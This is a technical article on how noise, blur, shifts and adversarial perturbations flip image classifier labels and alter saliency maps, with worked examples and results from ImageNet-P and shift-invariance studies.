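# How successive image perturbations change classifier labels and saliency maps

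## Class scores, image perturbations and saliency maps

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and computes a score for each class on a fixed list, such as the thousand object classes of the ImageNet dataset. It labels the image with the highest-scoring class. A slight distortion, such as a little noise, a faint blur or a two-degree rotation, changes all the scores. If the highest scores are close together, the label can change, then change back a few distortions later. Researchers compute saliency maps to see which pixels contribute to a class's score. These maps also change under distortion, either because the map for a given class changes or because the software switches to the map for another class.

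### Scores and margins

The last step of a classifier is usually the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define logits as the inputs to that function. With $z_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on image $x$, the probability of class $c$ is

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

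The probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. This is the top class, and the class in second place is the runner-up. The margin is the distance between them in logits, as in the definition that Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, use:

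$$\gamma(x) = z_{\text{top}}(x) - z_{\text{runner-up}}(x).$$

A classifier with three classes might assign logits of 6.0 to tabby cat, 5.5 to tiger cat and 2.0 to boxer dog. The probabilities are then roughly 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01, and the margin between the top two logits is 0.5. Because the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, a margin of 0.5 always makes the top class about 1.65 times as probable as the runner-up, regardless of the other logits.

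The top probability alone does not determine the margin. In the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network with a thousand classes labels a photograph of a dog "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. If the runner-up had 34%, the margin would be about 0.03 and almost any disturbance could swap the two. If the other 999 classes shared the remaining 65% equally, the margin would be about 6.3.

Some of the literature uses "margin" for the size of the smallest change to an image that changes its label. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, calls this the input margin and distinguishes it from the logit margin, which is a difference between scores. An image can have a large logit margin and a small input margin if the logits change steeply with the pixels. From here on, "margin" without a qualifier means the logit margin.

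### Sequences of perturbed images

A perturbation sequence is an ordered series of images $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$ that starts with the original image $x_0$. There are two ways to build one, and they are easy to confuse because the resulting rows of pictures look the same.

In the first, the steps accumulate, because the experimenter makes $x_{t+1}$ by changing $x_t$. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, designed an attack of this kind to alter saliency maps. It runs for 300 small steps and clips any pixel that moves too far from its value in $x_0$ back to the permitted limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on labels, works the same way, but its steps are chosen to change the class scores.

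In the second, every image is a separate distortion of the same original. Kalita and Singh apply six mild operators (rotation, brightness, Gaussian noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression), each to the untouched image, so the order of the distorted images is arbitrary. A series of increasingly strong blurs, all computed from $x_0$, is an intermediate case because the images are ordered by blur strength, but none is made by blurring the previous one.

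A label change, or flip, occurs when two images in a sequence have different top classes. The flip probability is the fraction of compared pairs that flip across a set of sequences, so it depends on which pairs are compared. If four successive images are labelled cat, dog, cat, dog, comparing neighbours gives three flips out of three. Comparing each later image with the original gives two out of three, because the third image has returned to "cat". Both counts are informative when the perturbations accumulate, but only the comparison with the original has a clear meaning when the distortions are independent. Kalita and Singh use this comparison in their label stability measure, the fraction of operators that leave the original label unchanged.

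### The size of a perturbation

Research on attacks mostly uses three measures of distance between images. Carlini and Wagner define them on pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

The $L_0$ distance between two images is the number of pixels that differ. Changing one pixel from black to dark grey gives an $L_0$ distance of 1, the same as changing it from black to white.

The $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Brightening one grey pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4 gives an $L_2$ distance of $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$.

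The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value. The same two pixels give an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.4, and brightening all the other pixels by 0.4 would not increase it.

Budgets for $L_\infty$ usually appear as fractions such as 8/255. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 brings it into the range from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each colour value of each pixel move up or down by at most 8 on the original scale, so a stored value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Ghorbani and colleagues write the same limit as 8, on the unscaled range. Readers can mix up the two scales when comparing papers, so *Foolbox* (2017), a software toolbox for testing robustness, divides every value by the width of the permitted range before it measures a distance.

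The three measures can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 8/255 to every value has an $L_0$ size of 50,176, the maximum, and an $L_2$ size of about 12, yet people can barely see it. Changing one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white has an $L_2$ size of only 1 and may be perfectly visible. Carlini and Wagner say that no such metric matches human perception perfectly. The measures match perception even less well for natural distortions, since a small rotation moves edges throughout the image and so changes many values by a lot. Kalita and Singh note that different kinds of operators do not generally share one budget.

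### Class maps

A class map $M^c(x)$ assigns each pixel or region of image $x$ a number for its importance to the score of a chosen class $c$. Both the image and the class are inputs to the computation, and the method is the same whether the class ranks first or 400th. A classifier with a thousand classes therefore has a thousand class maps for every image.

The oldest of the methods in common use is the plain gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to deep image classifiers. Close to a given image, the logit behaves approximately like a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the weights are its derivatives:

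$$M^c_i(x) = \left| \frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|.$$

One backward pass through the network computes the derivative of the score of class $c$ with respect to every pixel value. The saliency map uses the absolute values of these derivatives, and for colour images Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of each pixel's three. The map shows where a tiny change to a pixel would change the score most, but not whether the score would rise or fall.

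The choice of the logit over the probability matters because a class's probability can rise when only the scores of other classes fall. A map computed from $p_c$ therefore mixes in evidence about every other class. Simonyan and colleagues met this problem when they generated synthetic images to maximise a class. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes an extreme case in which an input adds the same amount to every logit and so has no effect on the softmax output.

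Shrikumar and colleagues also found that multiplying the gradient by the input improved the maps substantially:

$$M^c_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

This gradient-times-input map shows, to a first approximation, how much the class score would fall if a pixel's value were set to zero. Zero is black if values run from 0 to 1, but an average colour if the designers first subtracted the mean of the training images. The map assigns no importance to pixels whose value is already zero, however much they affect the score.

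Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass itself. Most of these networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones by zero. Let $a_i$ be the value that entered such a unit on the way forward and $R_i$ the signal that arrives at it on the way back from the class score. The unit then passes back

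$$R'_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R_i > 0]\;R_i,$$

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. Suppose three units had forward values of 2, 3 and −1 and receive backward signals of 0.4, −0.5 and 0.7. The ordinary gradient passes back 0.4, −0.5 and 0; guided backpropagation passes back 0.4, 0 and 0. The result shows, in fine detail, pixels that support the class score through an unbroken chain of positive influences, a condition that *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) spells out path by path. It is no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues say themselves.

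All three methods look only at the network's behaviour at the image itself, and a score can be locally flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, so the input plainly matters, but above $x = 1$ the function is flat and the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. Multiplying by the input does not help. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to $x$:

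$$M^c_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the input receives an attribution of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full rise. The map shows how much each pixel contributes to the difference in score between the image and the baseline, and its entries add up to exactly that difference. Sundararajan and colleagues defined the method for an output between 0 and 1, but it works equally well on a logit. Black pixels always get zero when the baseline is black.

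Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some learned feature is present. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted grids:

$$w^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k\Big),$$

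with $Z$ the number of cells in a grid. The map shows which broad regions contain features that raise the class score. It is coarse: 14 by 14 cells in the VGG networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, which software then stretches over the image. The final ReLU deletes every region that counts against the class.

### The displayed map

A saliency map can be computed for any class, but most demonstrations use the top one. Simonyan and colleagues printed maps for the highest-scoring class, Ghorbani and colleagues define importance for the predicted class, and the examples in *Saliency Maps* also use the top class. In one of these examples, the network labels a photograph of an octopus "eel" with a probability of 70%, so the maps printed beside it are for eel.

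The map displayed at each step is the class map for the top-scoring class, so its target class can change during a perturbation sequence without notice. *Grad-CAM* shows a photograph of a dog and a cat for which the "boxer" map covers the dog and the "tiger cat" map covers the cat (guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for both classes). If the two classes had almost equal scores and slight noise reversed their order, the highlighted region in the displayed map would move from one animal to the other, even though both class maps may have barely changed.

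Saliency maps show how noise changed the evidence only if they are compared for the same class. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, held the class fixed by computing maps of both original and attacked images for the predicted class, the true class and the wrong class that scored highest after the attack.

### Measuring how similar two maps are

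Researchers generally use three measures to compare saliency maps. One is top-$k$ overlap, the share of the $k$ most important pixels in one map that are also among the $k$ most important in the other. Two unrelated random maps of 50,176 pixels would share about 2% of their top 1,000.

Rank correlation compares the order of all pixels by importance. Ghorbani and colleagues use Spearman's version, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. Others use Kendall's, which *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes as the proportion of pixel pairs that stand in the same order in both maps. (The usual textbook formula also subtracts the proportion in opposite order.)

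Cosine similarity treats each map as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos(M, M') = \frac{\sum_i M_i M'_i}{\lVert M \rVert_2\, \lVert M' \rVert_2}.$$

A four-pixel map is enough to compare these measures. In this example, the original map is (9, 2, 1, 0), and we compare it with three altered versions.

| Altered map | Top-1 overlap | Top-2 overlap | Spearman | Cosine |
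|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0, 1, 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| (9, 8, 7, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| (8, 9, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.81 |

The first altered map has the highest cosine similarity to the original, because the one large value dominates the sum, but by far the lowest rank correlation, because the second and last pixels in order of importance have changed places. The second map keeps the original order, but two minor pixels become almost as important as the main one, and only cosine similarity reflects this change. For the third map, top-$k$ overlap with the original is zero at $k=1$ and complete at $k=2$. Real maps have thousands of pixels with values near zero, whose order is close to arbitrary, so a low rank correlation can come from pixels that no viewer would notice.

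A theorem in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) links higher cosine similarity to higher expected Kendall correlation. This gives some justification for training networks on cosine similarity, since rank correlation is not differentiable. Because the theorem concerns expected correlation, the relation can be reversed for individual pairs of maps, as in the first two rows of the table.

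All three measures are also unaffected by a class map's overall strength. If every entry shrinks to a tenth of its value, the top pixels, the order and the angle stay the same, so each measure still gives a perfect score.

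## Why the top class changes along a sequence

The label changes when the margin shrinks to zero and the top class ties with another. Past that point the other class leads, and the margin, now measured from the new top class, grows again. The images on which two classes tie for first place form the boundary between those classes. The logits can change smoothly across this boundary even though the label changes abruptly, because the label depends only on the order of the logits.

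### A four-pixel example

As an example, a linear classifier assigns four-pixel images to one of three classes. Each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights A = (4, 1, 0, 0), B = (1, 4, 1, 0) and C = (0, 1, 2, 5). The sequence starts at $x_0 = (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.18)$, and every step adds $d = (-0.1, 0.05, 0, 0.05)$, which darkens the first pixel and brightens the second and fourth.

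A's logit starts at $4 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.4 = 3.6$, B's at 2.6 and C's at 1.7. Each step changes A's logit by $4 \times (-0.1) + 1 \times 0.05 = -0.35$, B's by +0.10 and C's by +0.30.

| Step | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Top class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.60 | 2.60 | 1.70 | A | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 2.70 | 2.00 | A | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2.90 | 2.80 | 2.30 | A | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2.55 | 2.90 | 2.60 | B | 0.30 |
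| 4 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 2.90 | B | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 3.10 | 3.20 | C | 0.10 |

Class A starts 1 ahead of B, and its lead shrinks by 0.45 per step, so the two tie after 1/0.45 ≈ 2.22 steps and B then becomes the top class. C starts 0.9 behind B and gains 0.2 per step, so it replaces B after 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 steps. C also passes A after about 2.92 steps, but the label doesn't change then because B already has the highest score.

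The two label changes have different causes, which the labels alone do not show. By the first tie, A's logit has fallen by 0.78 and B's has risen by only 0.22, so B takes the lead mostly because A's logit fell. At the second tie, B's logit is still rising, but C's is rising faster, so C takes the lead.

### Distance and direction

How far is $x_0$ from each of the other classes? For a linear classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the shortest $L_2$ distance to a tie between the top class and class $k$ as

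$$\delta_k = \frac{z_{\text{top}}(x_0) - z_k(x_0)}{\lVert w_k - w_{\text{top}} \rVert_2},$$

where $w_k$ is the list of weights for class $k$. The numerator is the gap to be closed. The denominator is the fastest rate at which any change of the image can close it.

For B, the gap is 1.0 and the weights differ from A's by (−3, 3, 1, 0), a vector of length $\sqrt{19}$, so the distance to the boundary is 0.229. For C, the gap is 1.9 and the difference is (−4, 0, 2, 5), of length $\sqrt{45}$, so the distance is 0.283. C's gap is almost twice B's, but its boundary is only 23% further away. If C's logit were 0.4 higher, C would still rank third, but its boundary would be the nearest, at 0.224. The smallest perturbation that changes the label therefore does not always change it to the runner-up.

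These are the shortest distances, and each applies to one direction. In a direction $u$ of length 1, the distance to the tie is the same gap divided by $(w_k - w_{\text{top}}) \cdot u$, provided that this number is positive. Along $d$, the distance is 0.272 for B and 0.358 for C, so B overtakes A first. Brightening only the fourth pixel leaves the logits of A and B at 3.6 and 2.6 but raises C's by 5 per unit of brightness, so C takes over directly from A once the pixel has gone from 0.18 to 0.56. In the direction opposite to $d$, A's lead grows and no other class catches up.

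In a deep network, the rates at which class scores change differ from image to image. The DeepFool algorithm therefore treats the network as linear around the current image, estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class, moves to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the perturbations it found averaged only 0.19% of the length of the image vector. The procedure is greedy, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge, so a smaller perturbation may exist.

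The repetition matters because a single linear estimate can be badly wrong. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) used numerical optimisation to search for the closest boundary point to each image, and compared its distance with the linear estimate. Their 12-layer network separated ships from planes. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images very close to the boundary, and for others the factor reached 20 or more. Following the estimated direction until the label changed worked much better, giving an average distance 1.06 times that of the closest point they had found. For 7% of the images, however, the path left the range of valid pixel values before the label changed.

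Several classes usually lie near an image. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For each image they found the nearest boundary, then the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and different directions from the same image led to different classes. The mix of neighbouring classes was most varied for trucks and least varied for cars.

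Most directions of perturbation have little effect on the label. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identified 200 directions in which the boundaries of a small CIFAR-10 network curve most strongly. Many images share these directions, and noise along them changed labels much more often than noise at right angles to them. The share of a perturbation's length lying within this set of directions was 64% for optimised attacks, 25% for random noise (about what chance would give for 200 directions out of 3,072) and 10% for the difference between two photographs. An image can thus move a long way towards another photograph and keep its label, while a tiny attack changes it. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) reports a similar contrast in the class scores. In some directions, a growing perturbation pushes more and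 more images into one particular class, while in others the scores stay flat over a wide range.

### How far the logits must move

The margin also limits which perturbations can change the label at all. Kalita and Singh prove a bound that holds for any classifier and any perturbation. Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in the logits between the original image and the perturbed one, and suppose that class $j$ has overtaken the original top class. Class $j$ was at least $\gamma$ behind, where $\gamma$ is the original margin, so it must have gained at least that much on the top class:

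$$\gamma \le \Delta_j - \Delta_{\text{top}} \le |\Delta_j| + |\Delta_{\text{top}}|.$$

The sum of two numbers' sizes is never more than $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares, and including the other classes can only make the total length greater. Hence

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_j^2 + \Delta_{\text{top}}^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2 .$$

The constant $\sqrt{2}$ cannot be made smaller. If the top logit falls by 0.5, one competitor's logit rises by 0.5 and the others stay the same, the change closes a margin of 1. Here $\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$ is about 0.707, and $\sqrt{2}$ times that norm is exactly 1.

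In the four-pixel example, the original margin is 1.00. After one step, $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$ is 0.67, so a flip is impossible. After two steps it is 1.33, which is large enough for a flip, but the label is still A. After three steps it is 2.00, and the label has changed.

Step 2 shows that the converse fails. The bound uses only the length of the logit change, but a flip also depends on its direction. Adding 10 to all three logits would make $\Delta$ very long without changing the gaps between them. A perturbation can also raise the top logit, or mostly change the logits of classes too far behind to overtake it.

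Applying the bound requires $\Delta$, which normally means running the classifier on the perturbed image, and that already gives the new label. If the logits can change by at most $L$ times the $L_2$ size of the perturbation, a margin above $\sqrt{2}L$ times that size rules out a flip in advance, but $L$ is hard to determine for a deep network. Kalita and Singh instead measure $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$ under their six mild operators on a separate set of unlabelled images, and set a threshold that a new image's value should exceed at most 5% of the time. They certify any new image whose margin is above the threshold. This guarantees that at most 5% of images are both certified and flipped, as long as the new images resemble those used to set the threshold. In 84 runs the average was 0.02%. Because the rule is so cautious, it certified only 23% of images overall, and 1.2% for convolutional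 networks on CIFAR-10.

### What stability adds to confidence

Kalita and Singh tested whether a label that survives small perturbations is more likely to be correct. Their consistency score averages the share of operators that leave the label unchanged and the steadiness of the top probability. They compared it with softmax confidence, the top probability on the original image. They judged each score by the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

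For convolutional networks with a newly trained last layer, softmax confidence reached 0.876 and consistency 0.819, a difference of 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Consistency also did worse on average for transformers and for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

The margin explains most of this result. Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by margin and tested whether, within a group, the logits of wrongly classified images moved further than those of correctly classified ones. They hardly did, and the size of the movement separated the two with a score of only 0.515. A flip also depends on the direction of the movement, so label stability could still have helped to separate them, but the share of unchanged labels scored only 0.535 within the same groups. Images whose labels flip under mild distortions mostly have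 small margins, which can already be calculated from the original output.

The argument does not hold when the original output is itself distorted. On images with added noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. It also scored 0.83 at separating clean images from images attacked by PGD with a budget of 2/255. Softmax confidence scored 0.37, which is below chance, because the attack makes the wrong class very probable. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it by also optimising for stability. At 4/255, this reduced detection to 0.09, but it also cut the share of attacks that changed the label from 98% to 6%.

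### Labels that return

Along the straight line in the four-pixel example, the label changes from A to B to C, and no label returns. With a linear classifier, a label never returns along a straight line. Each logit changes at a constant rate along the line, so one class has a higher logit than another everywhere, nowhere, or only on one side of a single crossing. A class is on top where these stretches overlap for all its rivals, which is either a single interval or nowhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe this geometrically: the region of each label is a convex polyhedron. Three classes therefore allow at most two label changes along a line, and the logit of each new top class must have a greater rate of change than that of the class it replaces. In the example, the logits of A, B and C change by −0.35, 0.10 and 0.30 per step.

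A single bend in one logit can make the top class change and then change back. Suppose class A's logit stays at 1 while class B's is $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$ at position $t$ on the line. B's logit rises from 0 at $t = 0$ to 2 at $t = 1$, then falls back to 0 at $t = 2$. The label is A until $t = 0.5$, then B, then A again from $t = 1.5$. Comparing only the labels at $t = 0$ and $t = 2$ would miss both changes.

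Networks built from ReLUs have many such bends. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds all of them along a given line. The network is exactly linear between neighbouring bends, so the algorithm can locate every label change without sampling. They applied it to a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. On one line, the algorithm found a stretch of "strong left" that a plot of sampled points had missed, inside a longer stretch of "weak left".

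An image classifier's label can also change and then return along a straight path between two images. Fawzi and colleagues show a path between two ImageNet photographs with the same label that passes through the regions of four other classes. Such paths are not typical, since a random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time. However, each mixture tests only one point on a line, so more than 20% of lines could leave the region somewhere. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary checked whole lines in their network for ships and planes, and found that 11% of the lines between correctly classified ships left the "ship" region and came back. Their network has smooth units instead of ReLUs, so a label can return even without sharp bends in the network's function.

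When a label disappears and then returns along a straight line of images, the line has probably left and re-entered a single region with dents in it, rather than reached a separate region of the same class. For 1,000 pairs of images with the same label, Fawzi and colleagues always found a path with a few bends that stayed inside the region, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary could likewise connect every pair of ships. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) tested whether loops inside a region can shrink to a point without leaving it, and every pretrained classifier in the study passed.

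The analysis so far applies to straight lines, but many perturbation sequences do not follow one. If we start with the four-pixel image at step 2, where A leads by 0.10, and alternately add and subtract half of $d$, the labels are B, A, B, A, even though the classifier is linear. An alternating label in a series of noisy images may therefore mean only that the original image is close to a boundary.

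## Label changes under noise, blur, movement and video

Ordinary distortions come from camera movement, changing light or file compression, and are not chosen to mislead a classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-P, a collection of perturbation sequences made from ImageNet's validation images, to measure how often labels flip under such distortions.

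### How ImageNet-P works

Each sequence has more than 30 images and uses one of ten perturbations. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of photographs taken in poor light, and shot noise imitates random variation in the light. The other eight are motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt (a slight change of viewpoint) and scale.

A noise sequence starts with the clean image, and each later image is the clean image with fresh noise. In the other sequences, each image is a slight distortion of the one before. In a translation sequence, for example, the picture slides from right to left one pixel at a time.

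With $f(x)$ for the top class of image $x$, the flip probability over $m$ sequences $x_0, \dots, x_T$ is

$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_t) \neq f(x^{(i)}_{t-1})\big].$$

For noise sequences, Hendrycks and Dietterich replace $x_{t-1}$ by the clean image $x_0$:

$$\mathrm{FP}_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_t) \neq f(x^{(i)}_0)\big].$$

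Suppose six successive images get the labels A, A, A, B, B, C. Comparing neighbours gives two flips out of five, and comparing each later image with the first gives three.

If the later five images are independent noisy copies of the first, their order is arbitrary and affects only the number of flips between neighbours. Reordering the same labels as B, A, B, A, C gives five flips between neighbours, but still three against the first image. Each copy also has its own noise, so the typical $L_2$ distance between two copies is about $\sqrt{2}$ times their distance from the clean image.

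When perturbations accumulate, comparing neighbouring images isolates the effect of one small step. Comparing each image with the first would measure a distortion that keeps growing. After 30 steps of a translation sequence, for example, the picture has moved 30 pixels.

Some perturbations cause more flips than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each flip probability by that of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on the same perturbation:

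$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{\mathrm{FP}}{\mathrm{FP}_{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

They call this ratio the flip rate and its average over the ten perturbations the mean flip rate. AlexNet scores 100% by definition. Many later papers use "flip rate" to mean the plain share of flips, which this report calls the flip probability.

The top-5 distance also records changes below first place. Let $\sigma(i)$ be the rank that the class now in place $i$ held in the comparison image. Their formula amounts to

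$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big|\, i - \min(\sigma(i), 6) \,\big|,$$

which adds up how many places the current top five have moved, and treats every class from outside the top five as if it had been sixth. If the first and second classes change places, the distance is 2. If the fifth and sixth do, it is 1, and a complete reversal of the top five gives 12. Swapping the second and third classes also gives 2, although the label stays the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich average this distance over the same pairs of images and again divide by AlexNet's value.

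### The results of 2019

This table gives AlexNet's flip probabilities and the flip rates of ResNet-50, a deeper network with about half AlexNet's error rate. The last column is the product of the two.

| Perturbation | Compared with | AlexNet flip probability | ResNet-50 flip rate | ResNet-50 flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | clean image | 23.7% | 59% | 14.0% |
| Shot noise | clean image | 30.1% | 58% | 17.4% |
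| Motion blur | previous image | 9.3% | 64% | 6.0% |
| Zoom blur | previous image | 5.9% | 72% | 4.3% |
| Snow | previous image | 11.9% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Brightness | previous image | 4.9% | 62% | 3.0% |
| Translation | previous image | 11.0% | 44% | 4.8% |
| Rotation | previous image | 13.1% | 52% | 6.8% |
| Tilt | previous image | 7.1% | 57% | 4.0% |
| Scale | previous image | 23.5% | 48% | 11.3% |

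Zoom blur has the highest flip rate for ResNet-50 but one of the lowest flip probabilities, because AlexNet was fairly stable under it. Even low probabilities add up over a sequence. Thirty changes of scale, at 11.3% per step, produce 3.4 flips on average, and 30 changes of brightness produce 0.9. The same averages could come from a few flips in most sequences or constant flipping in a few.

More accurate networks were usually more stable. However, VGG-19 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but changed its labels slightly less often under translation. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, had a mean flip rate of 43.2%, compared with 58.0% for ResNet-50. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial attacks, cut the mean flip probability by 41% on a version of the test with small images, even though other researchers had already found attacks that defeated it.

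The two measures can also give conflicting results. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that batch normalisation, a technique that rescales values inside the network, made VGG-19 less robust to perturbations. Their tables show this for the mean top-5 distance, which rose from 78.6% to 80.5%, but the mean flip rate fell from 66.9% to 65.1%.

### One-pixel shifts

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) changed each of 1,000 random ImageNet images by one pixel, in a single step, and checked whether the top class changed.

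In one version, they cut a random square from the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel. The label changed for 6% to 7% of images in three networks from the PyTorch software library. In another version, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background, and moved it by one pixel. This changed 18% to 20% of labels in the same networks, and 29% in a ResNet-50 from the Keras library.

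Small pictures on black backgrounds are unlike the training images, and this appears to explain much of the difference. When Azulay and Weiss enlarged the picture to nearly the full input size, flips fell from about 30% to about 10% in the newer networks. They also ranked ordinary crops by their similarity to training images. One-pixel shifts hardly ever changed the label of the most typical images, but changed it almost 30% of the time for the least typical. Photographers tend to centre their subjects (nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the face), so a network can learn to keep the same label when centred pictures shift without learning to do so for pictures in general.

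Azulay and Weiss tried to rule out the possibility that these flips were only near-ties, as the margin account in the previous section would suggest. They measured how much the probability of the original top class changed. For the PyTorch ResNet-50, the average change was 0.04 for crops and 0.086 on black backgrounds. These averages do not settle whether the flips were near-ties, because they include all the images whose labels stayed the same.

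Convolutional networks can react to a shift in the image because most of them discard positions as they process it, for example by keeping every second value. The values they keep depend on where the image lies relative to the grid of kept positions. Without this step, a shift should have no effect, because a convolution applies the same filter at every position. Its output should move with the image, and averaging over all positions should then remove the movement.

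In an example from Zhang (2019), *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, max-pooling splits the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into pairs and keeps the larger value of each, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the signal by one place, with the value that leaves one end re-entering at the other, changes the output to 1, 1, 1, 1. The sum of the outputs rises from 2 to 4, so even their average changes.

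Zhang's remedy is anti-aliasing, a standard signal-processing technique that blurs a signal before discarding some of its values. His layer takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then keeps every second value. In the example, the two outputs become (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), and each adds up to 3.

Zhang measured how often a network gave the same label to two random shifts of the same ImageNet image. For ResNet-50, three blur filters of increasing strength raised this rate by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points, and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Doubling the number of layers raised the rate by only 0.6 points.

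In a revised version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks and found that they only partly solved the problem. The predicted label for small pictures on black backgrounds still changed in about 15% of cases after a one-pixel shift. They argue that blurring guarantees stability only in a linear system, because a ReLU can reintroduce fine detail after the blur. In their example, a blurred and subsampled signal is 0, 4, 4, 0 in one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 in the other, and both sum to 8. Deleting every value below 5 leaves sums of 0 and 6. A network that never discards positions does not have this problem. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10 that shifts did not affect at all, but this approach requires too much computation for large images.

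### More recent classifiers

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the shift test on newer models. They moved a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel image, so one edge lost a column of pixels and the other gained one, much as happens when a camera turns slightly. The table shows the share of 1,000 ImageNet images whose label changed, first for a random shift and then for the worst shift allowed.

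| Model | 1 pixel, random | 1 pixel, worst | 9 pixels, random | 9 pixels, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| open-CLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |
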